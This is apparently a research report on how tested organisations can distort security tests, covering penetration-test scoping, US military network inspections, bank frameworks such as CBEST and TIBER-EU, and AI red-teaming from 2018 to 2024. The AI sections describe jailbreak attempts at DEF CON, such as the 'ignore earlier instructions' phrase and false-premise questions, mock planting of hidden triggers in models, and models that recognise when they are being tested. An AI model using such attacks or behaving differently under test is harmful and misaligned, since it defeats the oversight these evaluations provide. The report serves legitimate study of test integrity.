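Most buyers can't afford the bottom row. One Danish interviewee called penetration tests "very, very expensive" and pointed out that a new vulnerability could make the result obsolete an hour after the software's release. A small company that can afford only five days of testing has to leave out most of its systems and may well learn more from a thorough attack on its payment system than from a brief look at everything.

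Buyers also have good reason to fear what testers might break. One British seller said most of its clients disliked having flaws exploited, so it held back. Other sellers exploited a flaw only when they were sure of the method, or asked the client first when a live service was at risk.

An honest buyer and a dishonest one can therefore order the same five-day test with the same list of forbidden methods. The honest buyer uses it to test the systems it is worried about, while the dishonest one chooses systems it already knows to be sound. The reports will look much the same, so a customer who wants to tell the two buyers apart would have to ask what the buyer considered testing and left out.

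### Narrow scopes, forgotten systems and fragile ones

The best evidence that buyers narrow the scope of tests to avoid bad findings is still what several CHECK buyers said about their peers. Testing firms say the same, but they usually earn more from a wider scope. The buyers don't have that motive, although they may like to think they are more scrupulous than their peers. Their testimony makes it likely that some public bodies did this, but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

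Saving money does not fully explain these narrow scopes. According to Knowles and colleagues, a public body could save money by having one wide test instead of a narrow one for the scheme and a voluntary one for everything else. The scheme's penalties and the prospect of looking worse than similar bodies discouraged this. Confusion may also have contributed. The official guidance on scope had only two pages of substance, and buyers wanted more so that everyone would apply the scheme consistently.

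Even an honest list of targets tends to miss weak systems. *A qualitative study of penetration testers and what they can tell us* (2023) drew on 24 interviews and found that vulnerabilities often arise in systems that their owners don't maintain or have forgotten, and owners can't list systems they have forgotten. PTES tells testers to agree on the exact ranges of network addresses with the client beforehand. Testers need this list for their own protection, but PTES notes that clients often resist because they expect the testers to find the network themselves, as an attacker would. In the British interviews, testers often found systems, particularly mail servers, that belonged to other companies and that the client had not mentioned, and they had to wait for permission.

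Old and fragile systems present a harder choice because they are the most dangerous to test and among the most likely to be weak. Rapid7, a security company that sells tests, says that some industrial control systems fail beyond recovery if they receive a single message they can't interpret, which rules out ordinary scanning. Happe and Cito's interviewees said much the same. Owners of power plants and similar facilities rarely have a spare one to practise on, so testers work during scheduled shutdowns, and keeping the plant available often matters more than testing it thoroughly. Rapid7 also admits that some testers are so afraid of causing an outage that they avoid safe tests that might have found something significant.

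Buyers of penetration tests commonly provide a copy of their software in a separate test environment, where testers can try destructive attacks without harming customers. This can make the copy a better target than the live system, but only if it matches the live system. A copy built freshly for the test may have the latest updates and none of the old accounts and hurried changes that have accumulated on the original. To find out, the testers would have to compare versions and settings, which would use up some of their few days.

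*Penetration Testing* (2009) advises testers to document and justify any restrictions on a test, because restrictions make the test less informative and the client needs to know this. This is good advice, but the client usually knows about the restrictions already, having asked for many of them. A customer or insurer who later sees a one-page summary needs the warning more.

### Switching systems off and repairing them for the test

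A narrow scope is at least recorded in a document, but an owner can also hide a weak server while leaving its address in the scope. The owner unplugs the server for the week of the test and plugs it back in after the testers have gone. The testers get no response from the server, so they have nothing to report about it.

Instructions to staff at American air bases show why this would work. Before a network inspection, Luke Air Force Base's *CCRI wraps up today* told users to log off at night but leave their computers on, because the system that installs security updates cannot reach a computer that is off. A vulnerability scanner couldn't reach it either. The base wanted its computers to be reachable, so its instructions show that hiding one would be easy, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it.

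Testers could catch an owner who took machines off the network just before a test by checking the previous few weeks of network records for machines that had been active until then. But the owner holds those records, and a tester with five days may not think to ask for them.

Repairing a server before a test is much better than unplugging it, even if the owner repairs only the systems in scope, because those systems become safer. The test result doesn't apply to the systems the owner left alone. However, one buyer told Knowles and colleagues that fixes often get undone, and several people said that clients tended to patch the individual fault without addressing its cause, so the same problems turned up again in the next annual test.

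The sellers are partly to blame for this. Only seven of the 32 said their reports included any root-cause analysis, and only nine gave clients a command or script to reproduce a flaw. Most offered to retest instead, usually for an extra fee. One seller described leaving out this information as a "business decision". A client who can't reproduce a flaw can't easily check later whether the repair is still in place.

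### Warned defenders and blocked testers

In most purchased tests, the security staff know that testers are coming. This doesn't matter if the test is meant to find flaws in software, which works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But it undermines a report that praises the staff for spotting the attack, just as a drill at a nuclear plant was undermined because the guards knew the plan.

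In June 2013, the inspector general of the US health department tested the network of the Indian Health Service, which provides care to Native Americans. Officials at the service knew about the test, but nobody told the staff who respond to intrusions, according to HealthExec's *Indian Health Service fails testing of IT security*. The testers gained unauthorised access to a web server. The service had not hired the testers and did not control what they published.

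Security staff who recognise the testers' internet address can block it, leaving the testers with little to report. A real attacker would switch to another address. But the testers interviewed by Happe and Cito said that clients commonly turned off firewalls and request limits for tests of websites and other internet-facing systems, so that the testers could work faster. The testers also overwhelmingly wanted more inside information, because it saved time and let them examine more of the system.

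When testers get help such as having the firewall turned off, a failure may exaggerate the danger from an outsider, but a clean result is stronger evidence of security than usual because they had an easier start. The study examined how testers work and what wastes their time. It didn't investigate cheating, so it can't establish that blocking is rare.

### Pressure on the report

A buyer who dislikes a finding can ask the tester to lower its severity rating, and a tester who refuses risks losing work next year. The interviews contain better evidence of a different pressure, which concerned employees' names.

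Some testers send deceptive emails to a client's staff. Of the sellers who discussed this with Knowles and colleagues, seven kept the people who fell for the emails anonymous and five did not. Two said that clients had pressed them for names, and one of these two said that when a client asked informally, they "may tell them, may not". These clients wanted more information, not a softer report, but this suggests that some testers will change what they disclose if a client asks in private. A client could ask for a lower rating in the same way.

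Lowering a finding's severity rating may also do more harm than it used to. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defences, warned that defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but attackers with AI can now chain together flaws that seem insignificant (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*). An organisation that repairs only its "high" findings would leave those flaws in place.

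### Inspections of US military networks

Military inspections show what happens when the date is public and the stakes are high, even though bases can't choose a lenient inspector. For years the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's communications, carried out a Command Cyber Readiness Inspection at each site. Ponder (2023) reports in *Command Cyber Readiness Inspection set for April 24-May 5*, an article about Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, that the score determined whether a site could keep operating its network. In *Scott AFB prepares for cyber inspection*, Wade quotes a similar warning that an air base due for inspection on 2–6 April would lose its connection if the inspectors found too many weaknesses.

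Kaiserslautern American's *DISA CCRI is here!* describes an inspection of Ramstein Air Base in Germany on 22–26 May. The communications squadron and its partners had spent eight months preparing for it, starting the previous September. The inspectors would examine 15 technical areas, five network-defence directives and 15 contributing factors. Some areas required at least six units under five different chains of command to work together.

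Eight months of preparation isn't necessarily gaming. Coordinating that many units takes time, and much of the work, such as installing updates, was what the inspection was meant to encourage. If the updates stayed installed and the units kept cooperating, the inspection made Ramstein safer.

Some inspected items depend on daily habits, though, which are easy to improve for a week. At Aberdeen, an unattended identity card in a logged-in computer counted as the most severe kind of finding. Officials also reminded staff to cover their laptop cameras and keep sweet wrappers out of the shredding bin. Old documents that staff shred before an announced visit are permanently removed, but inspectors who see no unattended cards during the visit learn very little about the following month.

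The bases distinguished between being ready for an inspection and being ready all the time. A sergeant at Ramstein wanted the base to become "Cyber Ready 365" once the inspection was over. Shaw Air Force Base announced that its communications squadron would move from "inspection readiness to constant readiness" after its own inspection, which implies that the squadron had not been constantly ready before.

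Officials tried to close this gap in two ways. Shaw reported that inspections had become unannounced so that staff would always be prepared, but Aberdeen published its dates in April 2023, so the rule did not always apply. Aberdeen also expected an order to hold inspections every two years instead of every three. Its inspection lasted 12 days, about 1% of a three-year cycle or 1.6% of a two-year one. More frequent inspections give a site less time to neglect security, but a site that knows the dates can still ignore its network for most of the cycle.

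### The new assessment of 2024

On 1 March 2024, after a nine-month pilot, the Pentagon replaced the inspection with the Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment, or CORA. The command wanted to shift the focus from compliance with rules to readiness for attack, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *JFHQ-DODIN to officially launch its new Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment Program* (2024). CORA gives priority to defences against known attack methods listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. It also concentrates on the boundary of each network, where it connects to the internet or to someone else's network.

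In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Has a New Cyber Resiliency Assessment Program*, Charles Wille, a senior inspector, called the old scoring and checklists "rigid" and said assessors needed to be able to change their criteria within days or weeks. A colleague, John Porter, said the main aim was for people to behave all the time as if an inspection were under way, rather than just prepare for one. A third official, Nicholas DePatto, looked forward to automatic assessments that would run continuously without the staff's knowledge and so end the cycle of "prep, assess prep, assess".

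Changing the criteria often is a sensible response to sites that memorise a checklist. Sites can still prepare, but they have to prepare for a range of attacks, which is closer to what the Pentagon wants. CORA was not the continuous assessment that DePatto described. Wille told reporters that the department did not yet know whether its automated tools were correct, and that CORA would help to check them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon shifting to new model for assessing network readiness* (2024). Human assessors are useful for this because they can catch a tool that reports excellent results while missing half the computers on a base.

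The new programme did not immediately end the old habits. Siemandel (2024), in *Department of Information Management is gearing up for the Cyber Operational Readiness*, describes the Washington Army National Guard preparing in April 2024, with help from a national team, for an assessment due that autumn. If the Guard failed, it could lose some or all of its network. It had months of notice and as much to lose as bases had under the old inspection. This was one unit in the programme's second month, so it is weak evidence of how CORA has worked since.

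Stanton's remarks in September 2026 are more worrying, because he also directs DISA, the agency that carried out the old inspections. He said that for three decades the military had "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance" of its networks. According to Lawrence, he insisted that operators could no longer put off installing updates. Those decades include years when bases prepared hard for inspections and risked disconnection if they did badly, so the inspections were evidently not enough to make them keep up maintenance in between. Stanton did not blame the inspections, and maintenance might have been worse without them.

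## Security tests whose terms are set by an outside authority

The inspectors of US military networks came from outside the bases, but everyone usually knew when they would arrive. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU, by contrast, decide when a bank must undergo a simulated attack, have to agree to the targets, and insist that the bank's security staff know nothing about it. But the bank still hires and pays the attackers.

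### CBEST

British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can order a test as part of routine supervision or after a security incident, and a firm can also ask for one.

The regulator first names the services that the test must cover, which are those whose disruption could threaten the financial system, the firm itself or its customers. The firm then proposes the computer systems behind each service and gives its reasons, and the two sides agree on what the testers will try to do to them. This order makes gaming harder, because a firm worried about its payments service cannot leave it off the regulator's list. However, the firm has more influence over which systems the test covers.

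The firm must hire accredited outside companies to gather threat intelligence and carry out the attack. Threat intelligence is research into who is likely to attack the firm, how they work and what they could find out about it in advance. The attack must be based on that research.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the companies a firm hires for the test to tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of manipulating it. The guide gives four examples of manipulation: excluding vulnerable or important systems, telling system owners or security staff about the test, altering the final report, and pressing the testers for a good result. The duty to report is a useful deterrent, but it depends on a company informing on its own client.

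The guide also allows the firm to fix a serious flaw at once if the researchers find it before the attack starts, but the firm must tell the regulator. The testers can then proceed as if the flaw were still there, so the repair protects customers without removing the weakness from the test.

### TIBER-EU and DORA

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018 and updated it in January 2025. National authorities choose whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for some financial firms. The detailed rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), came into force in July 2025.

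The DORA rules cover systemically important banks, the central depositories that record who owns securities, and payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, among others. An authority can excuse a firm if the risks don't justify a test. Firms that aren't excused must normally undergo one at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which applies to the large banks that the ECB supervises. The Commission modelled the rules on TIBER-EU, so authorities can use the older framework as a handbook for the compulsory tests.

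| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the functions to attack | Regulator names services; firm proposes systems | Firm selects; authority validates | Firm selects; authority approves |
| Who supplies threat intelligence | Outside company that the firm hires | Outside company that the firm hires | Outside company that the firm hires |
| Who knows at the firm | Small control group | Small control group and the board | Small control group and the board |
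| Live systems | Yes, barring legal or ethical obstacles | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the attack phase | About 14 weeks | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| Who signs off | Firm accepts the report; regulator reviews it and agrees repairs | Authority issues an attestation | Authority issues an attestation |

A full CBEST assessment takes about nine to 12 months. A European test can last longer, since preparation alone may take six months and the work after the attack more than four.

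### A DORA test from start to finish

If the ECB notifies a large bank in 2026 that it must undergo a test, the bank has three months to submit a project plan and a code name, and six months to submit its proposed scope. It cannot wait for a year when its defences are good, but it has several months to improve them.

The bank then forms a control group, and the authority checks its membership. Outside this group, only the board, the hired companies and the authority may know about the test. The European Commission intends this rule to prevent tip-offs, like the one that spoiled the 2003 drill at Y-12.

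Next, the bank selects the functions to test and sets "flags", objectives for the attackers such as gaining the ability to change payment records. The board and then the authority must approve this scope. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) makes it harder to narrow the scope quietly, because the bank has to explain why it left out any critical function. The framework also lets testers use the bank's entire network as a way in, so they can reach a flag through an old server that the bank has forgotten or chosen not to mention. Where another company runs part of the network, the bank's contract with that company may not allow testers to use that part.

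The authority also checks the testers' qualifications before the bank hires them. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. A bank therefore can't easily get a weak test by accepting the cheapest bid, though the rules allow exceptions when no qualified company is available.

The threat intelligence company proposes attack scenarios that together cover every function in the scope. After consulting the company, the testers and the authority, the head of the control group picks at least three scenarios, of which no more than one may depart from known threats. The authority must then approve the intelligence report. If the research points to a skilled criminal gang, the bank would struggle to test itself against a beginner instead.

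The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report to the control group and the authority every week. The authority must approve any change to the targets, flags or timetable, so the control group cannot rewrite the rules halfway through, as the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 did. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the inner defences even if the outer ones held. The testers must record this help in their report.

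The test doesn't automatically end if defenders spot the testers. The control group has to propose a way to continue in secret, and the authority has to agree to it. If the control group finds a critical flaw during the attack, it can start repairs in close consultation with the authority, while disturbing the test as little as possible.

After the attack, the testers have four weeks to write a report listing the flags they reached and missed. The control group passes it to the defenders and the authority. The defenders write their own report, and the two sides replay the attack step by step. The bank then writes a summary, but it would have trouble softening a finding because the authority already has both reports and must approve the summary. The bank must also identify the root cause of each problem and say who will fix it. Many ordinary test reports in Britain contained no root-cause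 analysis.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation, which certifies that the test followed the rules but not that the bank is secure. Under TIBER-EU, the attestation also names any functions in the scope that nobody tested. If a bank breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem, the ECB can end the test, order a repeat or refuse the attestation. TIBER-EU's grounds for invalidating a test include strong signs of foul play and loss of secrecy.

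### The simulated attack on the US Census Bureau

In the United States, an inspector general can have an agency tested and then publish the result. Real attackers broke into remote-access servers at the Census Bureau on 11 January 2020. A firewall stopped them from setting up lasting access, but IT Brew (2022) reports that the Bureau did not discover the breach until 28 January. The inspector general of the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, later had a red team test whether the Bureau could withstand an advanced attack.

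The exercise ran from August 2021 to March 2022, according to MeriTalk's *Census Bureau Comes Up Short Against Red Team Attack*. The team took over a domain administrator account, which gives broad control over a network's users and computers, and the security staff did not detect the takeover. FEDweek reports that the team reached hiring forms containing employees' home addresses and Social Security numbers, and sent fake emails. The team identified 11 weaknesses.

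The Bureau disputed that the access was unauthorised and said it had knowingly let the team in, according to The Record's *Census Bureau disputes Inspector General claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*. The objection is fair if the inspector general was claiming that the team broke through the outer defences. IT Brew suggests that the team had trouble getting in at first, so it may have needed help. But letting testers in does not explain why the staff failed to notice them taking over an administrator's account. The inspector general published a redacted report that the Bureau had to answer in public, whereas a bank's regulator would have kept such a dispute private. The Bureau said it would release a detailed action plan.

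### CISA's published assessments

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian government networks in the United States, has its own red team and publishes accounts of some of its attacks without naming the organisations. A February 2023 advisory describes a test that a large infrastructure operator had requested. The team moved between the operator's sites and came close to its most sensitive systems, but was kept out of one of those systems because it required a second form of identification. The defenders never detected the team, even when it tried to provoke a response.

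In July 2024 CISA described an unannounced attack by its own team on a federal agency. The team got in through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw and, separately, through phishing emails. It then found unsecured administrator passwords, took over the agency's main network and moved into a partner organisation's network. Again, the defenders noticed nothing during the covert phase. CISA's team then worked with them to improve their detection.

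The defenders did slightly better in a case that CISA published in November 2024. They found evidence of the red team's first moves but failed to act promptly, and the team took control of the network. The red team had entered through a hidden remote-control program that another company had left behind after an earlier security test. DORA's rules require testers to remove such programs when they finish.

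Three cases published by CISA show that defenders can miss an attack for its whole duration, which a test announced in advance would be unlikely to reveal. They cannot show how often organisations fail, because CISA chooses which cases to publish and two of the three organisations had asked for a test.

### What a bank can still influence

Much of the European system depends on the control group, a few employees of the tested bank who hire the attackers, hear about every detection and pass reports to the authority. Any of them could warn a colleague in the security team by phone, and the authority might see only that the defenders performed well. It could compare their performance with earlier incidents, but an improvement would be weak evidence of a tip-off.

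The companies hired to run the tests are the most likely to notice gaming, but those that want the bank to hire them again have a financial reason to keep quiet. In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), the regulators strongly encourage firms to change providers between tests and say they will look more closely at those that don't. Their stated aims are to bring in different testing methods and avoid relying too heavily on one company. Rotation should also give a provider less reason to please a particular bank, though it may still want a reputation for being easy to work with.

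The control group can also influence a DORA test by suspending it if the attack threatens data or essential services. It should do so in those cases, because a mistake on a live system could stop real payments, but it could also use this power to spare the bank an embarrassing result. If a secret test can't continue, the authority may let the testers and defenders finish it together, and that time counts towards the 12-week minimum. A reader would therefore need to know how many of the 12 weeks were secret.

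Real attackers also have methods that testers may not use. TIBER-EU forbids testers to threaten, bribe or blackmail employees. CBEST tests may leave out physical break-ins and attacks that flood a service with traffic, and testers may have to stop once they are in a position to do serious damage. These restrictions are legitimate, but even a perfect defence under them would not show that the bank could withstand an attacker who ignored them.

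Customers usually can't see the results. The regulators publish common findings without naming firms, because a detailed report would help real attackers. Even the regulators receive CBEST reports without technical details such as server names, which makes it harder for them to check a finding independently. But they can demand drafts as well as final versions, so if a firm pressed the testers to tone down a finding, the drafts might show the change.

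CBEST and TIBER-EU tests have no pass mark, which may discourage gaming as much as any of the rules do. A bank that expects help with a repair plan has less reason to hide a flaw than a public body that faces penalties under Britain's CHECK scheme. But supervisors still see the results, so the bank has some reason to want good ones.

### Whether these tests find more than ordinary ones

Security tests whose terms are set by an outside authority should in principle find more, because they follow an attack through people, procedures and several systems, and run for months rather than days. That is a good argument, but it doesn't show how much more they find.

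The Bank of England reports that testers used 469 successful tactics in 13 CBEST assessments in 2025, or about 36 per test. It does not report how many attempts failed, or what ordinary tests of the same firms had found. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets, and help desks that did not check who was calling. The regulators also found poorly tuned alarms and ineffective monitoring at some firms. A competent ordinary test could find most of the basic weaknesses, but it would be less likely to show whether security staff noticed an intruder exploiting them.

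The same report gives some reason to distrust firms' own assessments. As part of CBEST, firms rate their threat intelligence work, and an outside company reviews the scores. On average, firms exceeded their targets in every area, and the regulators took the high scores as a sign of well-established processes for detecting threats. Yet attackers got past weak detection in the tests. The ratings and the tests measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the ratings would have had too favourable a view of the firms' defences.

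A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to combine them with continuous automated checks. The ECB also calls TIBER-EU tests "snapshots". A bank tested every three years could let its defences slip between tests, as some American bases seem to have done between inspections.

To measure what secrecy and outside approval add, regulators could have a bank's usual testers examine the same systems shortly before the covert attack, without sharing their findings with the covert team. Regulators would then count the serious routes into the bank that only the covert team found. Both teams would need the same amount of time. Otherwise, regulators could not tell whether the covert team found more because of the secrecy and outside approval or because it had 12 weeks.

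## How AI developers adopted red-teaming, 2018 to 2024

A group of researchers urged AI developers to red-team their own systems in February 2018, three months before the ECB published TIBER-EU. Developers began doing so within a few years, but no regulator approved their targets, checked their testers' qualifications or asked to see drafts of their reports.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

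The NSA was already using red teams to assess classified systems in the 1980s, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed that AI developers borrow the practice from computer security and prioritise using it extensively, especially for critical systems. Several of the report's 26 authors worked at OpenAI.

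"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) defined red-teaming as attacks on an organisation's "systems and practices", with an optional blue team to respond, much as a bank regulator would define it. In AI, the nearest thing at the time was research on inputs designed to fool a system, such as an altered photograph that a program mislabels. There were many theoretical papers on this, but systematic testing of AI systems in real use had "only just begun".

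An appendix listed questions for later research, including what people could learn from the history of red-team exercises, whether such exercises could find most serious weaknesses, who should run them and how to motivate those people. None of the questions was about how a tested organisation might distort the result. In practice, developers soon organised most of the exercises themselves.

### The first tests of language models

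The idea of an AI red team predates the chatbot boom by several years, as CSET notes, but became widely known when developers applied it to large language models, the systems that write a chatbot's replies. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes several of the early exercises.

DeepMind attacked its model Gopher with test questions written by other language models, and used a program trained on examples of offensive conversation to pick out the bad replies. This method needed few people, but the program could detect only the kinds of offence in its examples. Anthropic paid online workers to provoke harmful replies from an early Claude model and released all 38,961 attacks. Some workers kept returning to the same subject because it easily produced a bad answer.

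OpenAI recruited specialists to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 and used their first findings to decide what to examine next. Anthropic had specialists look for national security risks in Claude 2, but considered the details too sensitive to publish.

These models are long obsolete, so the results don't show how current models would behave. Developers still use members of the public, specialists and other AI models as attackers.

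### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

In May 2023 seven developers agreed to a public test at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). White House science staff helped design the challenges. By August eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were taking part with their own models (Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*).

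Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the eight models. They tried, for example, to make a chatbot reveal a hidden credit card number or insist on a wrong answer to a sum. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that 76% of the submissions on faulty mathematics succeeded, as did 61% of those on false geography, but only 20% of attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. When one contestant asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore, although Qatar isn't a significant producer.

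The percentages cover 2,702 submissions. Contestants presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked, so the percentages don't show how often the chatbots failed in general.

Nobody could use the results to compare companies or to tell whether a particular company's chatbot was safe. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary, which says that some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. The published conversations also did not identify the developer. The organisers rightly pointed out that people use such a mixture of systems, and anonymity may have helped persuade eight competitors to take part.

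Employees of Google and Cohere, which had both supplied models, co-wrote the report, and the participating companies saw it before publication. The organisers said their analysis was independent, and nothing on the public record suggests otherwise.

The conference's second exercise, in August 2024, focused on one model, OLMo, and asked participants to show where its documentation was wrong or incomplete. Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in bounties, according to DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack*. A team of judges evaluated every report by hand (CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*). But a panel from OLMo's own safety programme decided which reports justified a change to the documentation (*To Err is AI*, 2024), so the tested party also helped judge the results. This matters less for OLMo than it would for most models, because anyone who doubts a ruling can download the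 model and repeat the test. A third exercise, in 2025, aimed to improve the standard tests that developers run on their models.

### Promises and orders that named red-teaming

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that both employees and outsiders would red-team their models before release. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October, required companies building the most advanced systems to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. The order also directed NIST to write "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", as Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recounts.

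The order mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as structured testing to find flaws, often "in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". A developer could meet this definition by using its own staff and telling everyone about the test in advance.

NIST asked the public for advice on red-teaming guidelines, and Feffer and colleagues analysed the replies. Companies and campaigners wanted a clearer definition of red-teaming, but they disagreed about external testing. Mozilla wanted independent testing, while Google thought the guidelines should call for external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", without explaining how to judge feasibility. Google also thought that developers need not publish many of the flaws found unless users had to act or someone had already exploited them.

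The government's definitions also differed. In November 2024, CISA's *AI Red Teaming* described the practice as "third-party" evaluation and as part of ordinary software testing. By that definition, a developer's tests of its own model would not count as red-teaming.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty. The companies' July promises had always been voluntary. The EU has since made adversarial testing compulsory for the most capable general-purpose models.

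### The survey by Feffer and colleagues

The survey, published in October 2024 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, examined six exercises: those on Gopher, two versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and the one at DEF CON in 2023. The researchers found that the exercises were all called red-teaming but had little else in common.

| Point of difference | Range among the six exercises |
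|---|---|
| Purpose | From one danger, such as risks to national security, to "harmful" behaviour in general |
| Version tested | From the model with its safeguards to one without them |
| Testers | Chosen specialists, paid online workers, conference visitors or other language models |
| Resources | From 30–50 minutes per task for crowds to six or seven months of testing before release |
| Disclosure | Three gave examples of harmful behaviour; only one of these released every attack |

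Testers who had half an hour tended to look for whatever they could provoke most quickly, so harder attacks might go untried. The full cost was not published for any of the six exercises, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how much effort a result represented. It was often unclear whether the developer had fixed what the testers found.

Red-teaming found problems in all six cases, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest may keep a company's own testers from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it lack the power to enforce it. This is plausible, but the six cases are weak evidence for it. The survey relied on public reports, and a company that quietly abandoned a model would have had little reason to publish a report. Developers may also have fixed the worst problems before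 release.

The authors also classified 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt with harms that people might reasonably disagree about, such as hate speech or bomb-making instructions, which are also available elsewhere. Only 19 focused on harms that the authors thought nobody would accept, such as leaking private data, and 14 covered both. The authors considered this emphasis a poor use of effort, and noted that attempts to prevent disputed harms had led some models to refuse harmless requests, such as how to buy a can of Coke. But they acknowledged that the main reason for asking about bombs is to test the safeguard. If a developer has trained a model to refuse, an answer proves that the safeguard is weak, even if the information is easy to find.

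Assumptions about the attacker also varied widely between papers. In some, the attacker could only type questions, while in others the attacker could tamper with the model's training. Two models could therefore both "pass red-teaming" after being tested against attackers with quite different capabilities.

Feffer and colleagues took the phrase "security theater" from critics of measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They did not apply it to all AI red-teaming, and accepted that companies might be red-teaming well in private. In all six cases they studied, red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They objected to using it as a "catch-all response to quiet all regulatory concerns", and feared it could become a stamp of approval if nobody had to say what the testers found or what the developer fixed. Their evidence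 is good on this point because it concerns what companies disclosed, but it can't show whether the private work was done well. Developers have since published much longer accounts of their tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

### What AI red-teaming left out

Most of these exercises tested what a model wrote, not how the company behind it responded to an attack. Suppose someone repeatedly tries to get instructions for a weapon from a chatbot. The usual AI exercise would test whether any of the prompts worked. An exercise like the one at the Census Bureau would also test whether the company's staff noticed, how soon they closed the account and whether they found the attacker's other accounts.

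Sven Cattell organised the first two DEF CON exercises. In a 2024 talk summarised by tl;dr sec, he called the first one "misnamed" because testing a chatbot for bias or rude answers involves no adversary. CSET had similarly compared prompt-based attacks to stress-testing software.

Research papers show the same gap. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on traditional red-teaming. None of the AI papers described the stage before an attack, when testers and their host agree on the scope and rules of engagement. Unlike a bank under TIBER-EU, a developer that never writes down a scope doesn't have to justify what it left out, and readers can't tell whether anyone narrowed the test.

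Few exercises had defenders who could be surprised. *Organization Matters* (2025) found through interviews that the same people or units often both attacked and defended. This can speed up repairs, but a team that plans the attack can't test its own alertness. Surprise matters a great deal if the company relies partly on people to watch for misuse, and less if the only defence is the model's training to refuse, although researchers have since found that some models can recognise a test.

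Some developers were already testing more than prompts. In 2023 Google described mock attempts to steal a model or plant a hidden trigger in it, and OpenAI told NIST that it tested ChatGPT again when the interface changed, even if the model stayed the same. Yet SEI's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026) still lists a narrow focus on the model and a weak connection to real-world harm as the main deficiencies. SEI, a research institute at Carnegie Mellon, employs some of the earlier critics, so this isn't independent confirmation.

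### The case for looking for harmful outputs

A test without an adversary is often the right one for a chatbot, because ordinary users can cause harm by accident. The contestant's question about Qatar could have come from a student. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the DEF CON report, argued that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' mistakes. Keeping defenders unaware would not improve a test for this problem.

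Gavin Klondike, a speaker quoted in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, called the AI version "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it covers safety and ethics as well as security. It does consider a wider range of harms, but it usually examines less of the organisation. Bullwinkel et al. (2024) drew on Microsoft's experience in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* and concluded that such harms are "pervasive but difficult to measure". Any such harm that a tester finds is still a real flaw, whether or not the exercise is called red teaming.

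The reply is much weaker as a defence of a clean result. Cattell argues that no developer can test every use of a model before release, and that outsiders should be able to report flaws and be paid for them as long as the model is in use. He thinks AI security should aim to make any successful attack "expensive and short lived". By that standard, a developer would have to report how much effort an attack took and how long it kept working, but it can't measure how long an attack keeps working before the model is released.

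## What AI developers control when outsiders test their models

Anyone can attack an AI model after its release, but outsiders who want to test it beforehand need the developer's permission. The developer decides which version they get, which safeguards are switched off, how long they have, what else they may see and how much of the result becomes public, and it usually picks the testers. None of these decisions is improper in itself, and developers' reasons for them are seldom public. Most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence that developers have this control, but don't establish that they abused it.

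Two organisations appear in many of these cases. METR is an American non-profit that tests advanced models and reviews developers' claims about their risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests models for dangerous abilities.

### Which version the testers get

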